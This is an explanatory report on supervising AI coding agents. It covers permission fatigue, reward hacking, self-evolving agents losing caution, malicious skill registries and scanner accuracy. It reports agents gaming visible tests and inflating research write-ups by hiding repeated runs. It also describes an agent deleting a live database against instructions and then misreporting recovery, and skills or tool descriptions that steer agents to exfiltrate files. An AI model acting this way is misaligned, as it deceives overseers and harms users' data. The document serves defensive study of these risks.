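Nobody can study hundreds of permission requests a day and still get much done, so people have to choose which ones to check closely. It would be sensible to skim requests to read a file and look carefully at requests to delete one, and many people say they do. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). But 77% checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to grant read permission than other kinds.

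If people work this way, most of the requests they approve without reading would do little harm. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, which could be reasonable if the agent had proved reliable. One interviewee found it "really exhausting" to read and approve every request, and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

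Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence against this favourable interpretation. In it, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command of the kind that selective reviewers say they stop to examine. The low stakes may explain some of those approvals, but people's accounts of what they check could easily describe their intentions better than their behaviour. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap in code review, where participants were confident about most of the defects they had missed.

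Choosing which requests to check also depends on recognising which are dangerous, and an approval prompt often doesn't contain enough information to tell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effects clear (some reports involve both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader would have to open the script. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often a prompt led someone to prevent harm.

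The shift is easier to justify for the direction and quality of the work. An engineer can save hours by rejecting a bad plan or interrupting an agent that has misunderstood the task. She would learn little from approving each file edit, because she can read all the changes together at the end and undo them if necessary.

Watching an agent is much less useful when a harmful action takes only a second, because interrupting the agent afterwards won't restore deleted data or make a leaked password secret again. Engineers who no longer examine such actions in advance could review a record of them later, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. Many of the others seem to have stopped checking actions closely in advance without starting to review them afterwards.

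## What goes wrong when generated artefacts are only partly checked?

A faulty skill, tool or workflow can do damage on every run that uses it, whereas the damage from an agent's unchecked harmful action often ends with that action. The fault can also stay hidden for months, because the engineer usually sees a score, a summary or a list and not the artefact that produced it.

### High scores without the intended result

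People who can't read everything an agent writes often rely on tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can still be wrong with code despite a perfect test result. Coding agents built 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system. While working, they could run a set of tests that each covered one feature. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows in separate queries, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

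The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The problem grew with program size. For every tenfold increase in size, the smallest gap between the two pass rates among the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. But ordinary mistakes would produce the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they found it harder to make features work together. Whatever the cause, the visible tests are a poor guide to quality because they gave almost the same result for good and bad programs.

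Self-improvement can add to the risk. *Darwin Godel Machine* warns that changes guided only by a benchmark may conflict with what people want, and an audit in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) found agents breaking the rules while building other agents, even in ordinary runs. But in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents with repeatedly rewritten harnesses gamed their scores less often on held-out tasks, although the experiment doesn't show which rewrites were responsible.

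Asking an agent to check its own work for the problem doesn't reliably fix it. An appendix to *SpecBench* describes agents that revised code up to 100 times to make it faster or better. In one set of tasks, periodic self-review cut the share of misleading gains from 79% to about 60% at some settings and had no effect at others. In another set, one version of the review raised the share from 44% to 65%. Some of the gains counted as misleading were probably genuine, because speeding up one part of a program doesn't always make the whole program faster.

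### Mistakes that outlast the task

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when agents save something from one task and use it in another. They call the harmful cases *misevolution*, where an agent changes itself to improve and the change leads to unwanted behaviour.

One test of agent-written tools used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking a file archive into a folder, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose path leads outside the folder, so that unpacking it overwrites something important. Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o, a difference of only five cases.

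In the published figures, the tool itself was flawed in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a check when using it. An engineer who inspected every new tool perfectly would therefore have prevented only about half of the failures. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool was sound for its original purpose, but it left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

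Saved notes can cause trouble in the same way. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to good ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions suddenly became much worse. Shao and colleagues also gave seven models hand-written histories in which a questionable shortcut had often succeeded. The models took an action that harmed the user or the business in about 72% of the 40 cases, and in none of them without the histories. The histories were built to mislead, so the 72% is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Telling the models to treat the notes as reference material and decide for themselves reduced the rate to 51%.

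*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that an observation can lose its context and limits when an agent turns it into a reusable instruction. In the nightly job, the agent's remark about the payments tests left out the outage. A later agent may add a rule based on that remark, such as one to skip the payments tests to save time. Shah and Kathrotia describe a related problem in which a program adds a rule after each new failure, until the instruction file is long and contradicts itself.

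A workflow can become less safe even when none of its instructions looks wrong. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, the search method that revises workflows in a tree, to improve a workflow for short programming exercises. They then tested the original and improved versions on requests for malicious code, which the search had not used. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the original one-step workflow to 5.6% with the improved one, while the share of requests fully carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

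The improved workflow simply produced three answers independently and chose among them, which is sensible for ordinary programming. But when one answer was a harmless simulation and another a working malicious program, the selection step could select the malicious program because it was more complete. Adding an instruction to consider safety at that step reduced the success rate of the malicious requests only to 77.5%. This was a single search with one fairly old model that already complied with most such requests, so the size of the change may not carry over. But the search went wrong because its score left out refusals, just as the score in Han and Kim's experiment left out citations.

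### Does harmless work make an agent less cautious?

An agent may become less likely to refuse harmful requests after learning from harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through real bug reports for three rounds and save the strategies that helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before the exercise and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. The share of these requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

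*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely. Agents built on seven models saved notes from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, then received harmful requests. With the notes, every model complied more often on all three safety tests.

A longer prompt can also change how a model behaves, so the researchers tested extra instructions of equal length in place of the notes. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% of requests at first, 51% with its notes and 38% with the extra instructions. Most of the change therefore came from the content of the notes. Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done and rarely include a reason to stop.

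Some of the increase came from greater skill rather than less caution. In the household test, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the notes helped the agent format its commands correctly. Without the notes, it would have attempted the same harmful task and failed. Adding notes about past refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

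These experiments concern people who ask for something harmful. An engineer who only wants her test failures sorted would not notice the change, and it might never affect her. The change matters more for an agent that reads requests from strangers, such as one that answers bug reports on a public project.

### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

A saved skill can also make an agent respond harmfully to a harmless request. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude Code for a *Git hook*, a script that runs automatically at certain points when people work with a repository. The hook sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team server, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard one. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard hooks in a new copy of the repository, a request that is safe without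 the skill. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that sends the settings file to an outside address.

Mao and colleagues ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks in each sequence mixed nine malicious tasks with nine related harmless ones, and the agent updated its skills after every three. The researchers then erased everything except the skills and gave the agent the last three tasks, all harmless, in a new session. Of the 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method they tested, all produced unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the new session, and 15 did harm there.

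On average, the agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the tasks in the new session. When the experimenters replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%. Harmless experience made Zhao and colleagues' agents more willing to obey a harmful request, but in this experiment it rarely led to harm when the request was harmless. An ordinary team's rate should therefore be much closer to 1.5%, unless outsiders can give its agents tasks.

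Even a few malicious tasks can increase harm, however. Mao and colleagues examined more closely two combinations that did some harm even without malicious tasks. The share of harmful results rose from 16% to 35% after the first three malicious tasks and to 41% after all nine. Mixing harmless tasks into the same update made little difference, because the unsafe step stayed in the skill while the agent improved the rest.

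Someone skimming these skills could easily miss the unsafe steps. A model rated how legitimate each one would look to a reviewer, and most combinations scored around 4 out of 5. Writing the skills also raised the agents' success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so an engineer who judged the skills only by whether the work got done would often have kept them.

The researchers also tried checking skills automatically with their own method, SafeEvolve. One model marks unsafe passages in a new skill, and another deletes or narrows them. SafeEvolve later retires skills that have led to harm. A second version also replays some harmless tasks before it accepts a deletion. The comparison used one agent and two methods for writing skills, so each row covers 150 tasks in the new session.

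| Check on the skills | Harmful results | Harmless work completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| The same procedure, judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with replayed tasks | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The three kinds of check left 12, 6 and 8 harmful results out of 150, compared with 32 without any check. These counts are too close to show much about which check is safest, but the differences in completed work are larger. Judging skills only by their usefulness removed more than half of the harm and also got the most work done, perhaps because many unsafe skills were also poor in other ways. All the agents ran on MiniMax M2.7, and other models may write different skills.

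### Reports that make the work look better

An engineer who doesn't read an artefact often reads the agent's description of it instead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared such descriptions with the records of the work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch used a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

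The write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol both made the results look better than they were. When the models couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. The records show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats briefly and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out.

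A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the engineer's agent writes a new sorting skill that is no better than the old one. Both label 80% of failures correctly on average, and chance moves the result of a trial up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the agent runs ten independent trials and reports the best, the expected result is

80 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 83%,

where 1.54 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the best of ten normally distributed results and their mean. The engineer would see a gain of 3 points from a skill that changed nothing. She could discover this by asking how many trials there were, or by running the skill once on failures the agent hadn't used.

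The write-ups also described the models' methods as new, although the models' reasoning showed that they had built on existing work. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the paper during training, got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method and didn't mention the source. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They left out the important facts, so someone who checked them sentence by sentence could have found nothing wrong.

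The study covers one research problem, and Owen and Bye can't tell how far the models were cheating, confused or inconsistent. The task was demanding and the agents had little success to report, so agents may describe routine work more accurately. But agents also misreport work outside research, as the false claims of completion in Wu and colleagues' survey show.

In a workflow, a person may never read the misleading report. A subagent returns it to the script, which inserts it into the next subagent's prompt, and later agents treat it as fact. The better version of the nightly script reduces this risk by having a second subagent look for evidence against each label.

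The engineer should still confirm that the second check took place. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents ignored explicit rules about how often to get reviews from AI tools. A script that starts the reviewer is safer than a skill that tells an agent to ask for a review, because the agent can't skip a step that the script controls.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

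Dividing a task among agents can leave part of it undone even if every agent follows its instructions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on two programming tasks. In each team, a manager agent split the task into eight parts and wrote instructions for eight coding agents, which each completed one part. Every agent in a team used the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

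One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even without a single unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

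(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to favour one goal over the other. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents, which means 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

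The other task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers but include little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A team that tested its model on only one task, or tested only one agent, could not have reliably predicted these results.

The teams' programs also saved money, but the teams do not appear to have made that trade-off knowingly. A model read the records of the sepsis runs and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams. Agents that did notice a problem outside their own part were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* when people do it.

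Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced what it identified. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

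Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked:

| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task, otherwise unreliable |
| Review of each part before acceptance | Unreliable |
| The same review, with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program | Unreliable |
| Telling every coding agent that it is responsible for safety | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |
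| Requiring coding agents to report concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |
| A safety document, written by the manager before it divides the work | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| A safety lead, one coding agent that answers for the whole program and may edit any file | Large improvement with some models, uneven with others |
| The safety document and the safety lead together | Closed the gap for every model on the sepsis task and for most on the news task |

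The failure of the reviews is the most useful result for engineers, because adding a reviewer is a natural response. A reviewer could only accept one agent's part or send it back, whereas a safety lead could repair a problem wherever it began. The comparison also suggests that making everyone responsible has much the same effect as making no one responsible. The combined remedy worked least well with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where teams remained 8 points behind.

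The researchers also tried the most promising remedies on consulting proposals, replacing the safety lead with an ethics lead. The results with Opus 4.1 were similar, while most other models had smaller gaps to begin with. All the experiments used Claude models, and no person supervised the teams while they worked.

The nightly job has the same weakness. The subagents that label failures or check the labels each see only one test. If 12 tests failed because of the same outage, none of these subagents would be responsible for detecting it. Improving the instructions for reading a single log wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in how the script divides the work. The engineer could add a final subagent that reads all the labels together, compares them with the server's records and is allowed to correct any of them.

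### What has gone wrong in practice

The best-known accident with a coding agent happened in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and builds applications, deleted a live database. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention it as an example of an irreversible error that threatens whole systems. The database belonged to an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. By his public account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it could still alter live data and ran the deletion command without asking. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

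Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. That remedy fits the cause, because Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation and nothing in the harness enforced it. Public accounts describe a harmful action by an agent with too much access, but they don't trace the deletion to a skill, workflow or other artefact that an AI system had written.

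In the first full run of the Bun translation in 2026, the workflow Claude had generated let agents discard one another's changes. By Sumner's account, the consequences were much smaller, because he was watching and had Claude correct the workflow. The conflict appeared only when many agents worked at once, so his trial on three files had not exposed it.

Public evidence of serious harm from generated artefacts is scarce. The measurements of misevolution come from experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures. Such harm may be rare in practice, but it would also be hard to recognise. If an agent breaks the payments code because of the false remark in the context file, the record will show that the agent saw a failing test and carried on. Anyone investigating would probably blame the agent, unless the team had also kept the instructions the agent loaded that day.

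## How safe are the public skills and tools that agents install?

Instead of having her agent write a skill for sorting test failures, an engineer can install one from a public *registry*, a website where people share skills. Registries usually record which account published a skill, but not whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Studies of registries therefore measure the safety of what agents install, but can't show whether AI-written skills are more or less safe than others.

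### Why a text file can be dangerous

A skill looks like documentation, but an agent acts on it. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that harnesses typically pass a skill's text to the model as if it came from the user. A stranger's instructions then carry the same authority as the engineer's own. If the skill includes scripts, they usually run with the engineer's access to files and passwords.

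Reading a skill gives only a rough idea of what an agent will do with it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent followed 39 real skills in an isolated environment and ran 144 commands. Only two of the commands appeared word for word in the skills. About a third had a kind of effect not found in any of the code examples in the skill being followed.

Tools that connect through MCP carry a similar risk. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents may treat a tool's description as instructions, and that attackers have changed descriptions to exploit this.

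### How many skills are vulnerable?

An author designs a *malicious* skill to do harm, whereas a *vulnerable* skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, whatever its author intended. For example, a vulnerable skill may install another software package without specifying a version. If an attacker later takes over that package, the skill will install the attacker's version, even though the skill's author may only have copied a carelessly written template.

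In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two registries in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. They removed duplicates and skills that had been deleted, were very short or were not in English, which left 31,132. They used automated text scanners and rules for risky code and phrases to pick out 12,847 candidates, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess each one in context. They found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

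To test this detector, two researchers labeled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results. A third researcher helped settle their disagreements, and they counted 63 vulnerable skills. The detector found 52 of the 63, a recall of 82.5%. It also wrongly flagged 8 others, for a precision of 86.7% (52 of 60). Correcting for the missed skills and false alarms raises the estimated share of vulnerable skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

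Many of the weaknesses are minor. About 12.8% of all skills had only low-severity problems, such as unspecified package versions, and 8.1% had patterns that could be careless or deliberate. Another 5.2% had patterns that Liu and colleagues consider likely signs of malice, such as hidden instructions. That label seems too strong, because they examined 87 of the riskiest skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in only 23. Legitimate security tools also set off the detector, since they often have to read passwords or search for sensitive files.

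Of the skills with scripts, 40.6% were vulnerable, compared with 24.2% of those without. But only 11.5% of skills had scripts, so an engineer who avoided them would exclude only about one in five vulnerable skills. Recently updated skills were no safer than others.

There is less evidence about public MCP tools, which come from programs called MCP servers. Liu and colleagues cite an early study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and manipulated tool descriptions in 5.5%.

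### How many are malicious?

In January 2026, a team with the same lead author searched the same two registries for skills that did actual harm (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). Using rules and a language model, they flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills as suspicious. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, and recorded what the skill did to files and where it sent data. Of the 762 that behaved suspiciously, two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

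This is far below the 5.2% in the vulnerability study because the standard of proof was much higher. The researchers required evidence from the skill's behavior as well as a suspicious pattern in its text.

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) by imitating well-known brands with a shared template. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that 81% of the 703 malicious skills in one collection came from two accounts. The number of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on how many copies a few attackers upload, and a registry can remove many of them by closing one account.

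The harmful part of a malicious skill can be very small. One was a copy of a legitimate skill in which three added lines, in a file of 487, led the agent to upload the user's files. Comparing the two versions would reveal the change, but someone reading only the copy could easily miss it.

The count of 157 is a minimum. Liu and colleagues didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns, and they ran the others for no more than 60 seconds at a time. They reviewed 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and judged 1.9% to be missed attacks, which suggests about 78 more among all the unconfirmed candidates.

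Another 93.2% contained code that would run only under conditions the test hadn't created. The researchers call these skills dormant malware, which would mean more than 3,800 additional malicious skills. But ordinary programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions, and nobody observed these skills doing harm. The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157, but the study can't establish by how much.

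### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms when so few skills are malicious. Suppose a hypothetical scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the 157 confirmed skills were the only malicious ones, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 149 | 8 | 157 |
| Not malicious | 4,911 | 93,312 | 98,223 |
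| Total | 5,060 | 93,320 | 98,380 |

The share of alarms that are right is

149 / (149 + 4,911) ≈ 3%.

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because 5% of the many harmless skills is far more than 95% of the few malicious ones. At 15 minutes per flagged skill, a person would need 1,265 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of the harmless skills. If it still wrongly flagged 5% but there were ten times as many malicious skills, about 24% of the alarms would be right.

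The real search gave a similar result. The researchers confirmed 157 (3.7%) of the 4,287 skills that looked suspicious. They also estimated that at most 1.1% of an existing rule-based scanner's alarms were correct.

An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect a skill, not proof that it is malicious. If a registry blocked everything this scanner flagged, it would remove about 33 harmless skills for each malicious one. A clean result would be much more informative, since only about one in 12,000 unflagged skills would be malicious. Real scanners miss more malicious skills than this one.

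### What scanners miss

*Static* scanners examine a skill's files without running them. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a test of their own static scanner on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by adding harmful material to real skills. It caught 62% of the malicious skills, but the rate depended strongly on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Caught |
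|---|---|
| Sending private data to an outsider | 26 of 28 |
| Manipulating the agent through ordinary language | 5 of 12 |
| Destroying the user's files | 0 of 11 |

The scanner missed the destructive skills because they used the same commands as legitimate cleanup programs. The two differ in which files they delete and whether the user wanted to keep those files. The groups are small and the attacks artificial, so the exact rates may not carry over to real attacks.

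On this test, where almost 12% of the skills were malicious, 63% of the scanner's alarms were right. If it had the same error rates on a set of 98,380 skills with 157 malicious ones, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Comparisons between scanners should therefore account for how common malicious skills were in each test.

Scanners' rankings also depend on which malicious skills are used to test them. Guo and colleagues tested nine scanning tools in 12 configurations. The strongest caught 98.4% of attacks in code but did much worse on attacks in written instructions. VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when the test included only malicious skills found in public. Most of those skills delivered malware through a fake software requirement, which is closer to what antivirus programs are built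 to recognize.

Using several scanners helps, but their results can be hard to reconcile. ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, uses three. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them had rated. To check which scanners were right, two people with security experience judged 180 skills from a pool of 276 without seeing the scanners' results. They looked for any concern that warranted human review, not only malice.

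| ClawHub scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Static rules | 22% | 75% |

Even among the skills that no scanner flagged, an estimated 24% needed review. The pool was not a random sample of ClawHub, so these figures describe the scanners better than the registry as a whole. User feedback offers little guidance, since 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments.

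A skill can also be unsuitable for a particular team even when a scanner correctly rates it as not malicious. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports 705 skills that ClawHub and all its scanners rated clean, but that contain instructions for an action many organizations forbid. A manual check of 100 confirmed that 92 contained such instructions and found no sign of malice in any of them. A general scanner has no information about whether the engineer's company forbids the action.

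### Harmful combinations of harmless skills

Scanners usually examine one skill at a time, but agents often use several together. One skill may have a good reason to read private settings, and another to send information to an outside service. An agent that has both can disclose the settings even though neither skill was designed to do so.

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this problem with public skills in an isolated environment. For each of eight kinds of harm, the researchers chose 70 pairs of skills whose combined abilities could cause it. About 98% of the individual skills passed each of three scanners. When the agent received a harmless task, 17.0% of the pairs caused the harm, compared with 3.1% of pairs chosen at random.

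The 17.0% applies to pairs selected because they could be dangerous, so it is a poor estimate of an ordinary user's risk. The rate for random pairs is more relevant, though engineers choose skills that suit their work, and those may be more or less likely to interact than random ones.

Testing every combination of skills would be impractical. A set of n skills contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so an engineer with 20 skills has 190 pairs. ClawHub's 67,453 skills would make almost 2.3 billion, not counting larger groups. Limiting what an agent can read and send is more practical, because the limits apply whichever skills it combines.

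### What registries and vendors have done

The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. ClawHub now also checks skills before listing them. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, describe how a language model combines the three scanners' results with information about the skill's origin. It then gives a verdict and produces a *skill card* that documents the skill.

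At the end of May 2026, the verdict was "clean" for 61.9% of skills, "suspicious" for 37.8% and "malicious" for 206 skills, or 0.3%. No scanner had flagged 50 of those 206, so the additional information appears to help. But "suspicious" only means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. Users may start to ignore a label that applies to more than a third of skills, as people do with other frequent warnings.

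Outsiders now have less information to check ClawHub's work. Xiong and Zhang report that the site's public archive of skill files became inaccessible during their study and that its pages stopped showing users' comments.

Vendors have mostly offered advice and standards. Anthropic's documentation recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others thoroughly. NVIDIA's standard for verified skills requires scanning, review, a skill card and a digital signature. The signature lets users confirm that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it. ClawHub had proposed signatures but not introduced them when Koc and colleagues wrote in June.

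A check at upload can't catch malicious code that attackers add later, but signatures would help. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added malicious code. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports another large group of harmful skills.

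Later that month, the skills.sh registry was still offering a malicious skill with a "pass" from three security audits, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The attacker had also used a stolen access key to add the malware to 20 repositories belonging to real developers, so even an engineer who installs skills only from publishers she knows could receive a harmful one.

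## Which checks work when people cannot read everything?

A skill from a public registry can pass three security audits and still be malicious, and a harmless one can perform its task poorly. Before adopting any generated artefact, an engineer can test it on tasks with known answers and compare it with what she uses now. She can do this without reading the artefact, but she needs to know how far to trust the score.

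### When the best score is only luck

Suppose her agent writes 20 versions of the skill for sorting test failures and tries each one on 100 old failures. All 20 are equally good, and in the long run each labels 60% of failures correctly. On any particular 100 failures, the scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so she should expect a top score of

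60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%.

The winning skill would score about nine points above its true rate. This gap is smaller when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. It also shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that halving it takes about four times as many tasks. With 400 failures, the expected top score would still be about 65%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the problem in small models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving arithmetic problems. A program kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher, and the researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out tasks. When the program compared rewrites on 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

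The optimiser GEPA had the same problem. With 16 validation tasks, its validation score for classifying questions rose by 38.8 points, about twice the held-out gain of 19.2. The held-out gain was about the same with 256 validation tasks, so the small set inflated the measured gain without making the prompt worse.

A team that already has a good skill has more reason to distrust gains measured on a few tasks. When Hu and Tang started from a competent instruction, comparisons on 16 tasks suggested gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two datasets, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other. None of these experiments involved code or agents, where variation from run to run should make the problem worse.

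Scoring the first and last instructions on only 64 tasks that the program had never used removed the bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Once she has a winner, the engineer can test it against her current skill on failures that played no part in the choice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks she needs. To detect a real rise from 60% to 66%, using different tasks for each skill, she needs

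n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.06² ≈ 1,010 tasks per skill.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

A *paired* test needs fewer tasks because both skills attempt the same ones. Some failures are easy for both skills and some are hard for both, and these no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose only the new skill is right on 13% of failures and only the old one on 7%. The difference is still 6 points, but the outcomes differ on just 20% of tasks, so she needs

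n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.06²) / 0.06² ≈ 430 tasks.

With her 200 old failures, a paired test could reliably detect an improvement of about 9 points. She could detect a smaller one by running each task several times, if much of the noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same task. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

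These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If 12 tests failed because of one outage, a skill that recognises the outage will probably label all 12 correctly, so they provide little more information than a single test. On a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the uncertainty was three times as large as the simple formula gives. The engineer should therefore count outages and bugs rather than failed tests.

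Published comparisons can fall short of this standard too. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What held-out tasks can miss

A search for a better harness can find a shortcut that also works on the held-out tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* gives an example from a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. Some questions include the option that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option was right every time it appeared in the search tasks, and one evolved harness selected it automatically. The harness's overall score of 60% on held-out questions did not reveal that it was right on all 53 that included the option but on only 22 of the other 71.

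The engineer can guard against this by scoring each kind of failure separately. A skill that handles outages well but misses every bug from overlapping operations would then stand out. If she suspects a shortcut, she can use the paper's method of disabling the suspicious rule and rerunning the test.

Reading the artefact is sometimes quicker. In a simulated household, an evolved harness completed every task used in the search and almost all the held-out tasks. Anyone who opened the file could have seen that the harness was a 503-line program of fixed rules that never called the language model.

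### Keeping what already works

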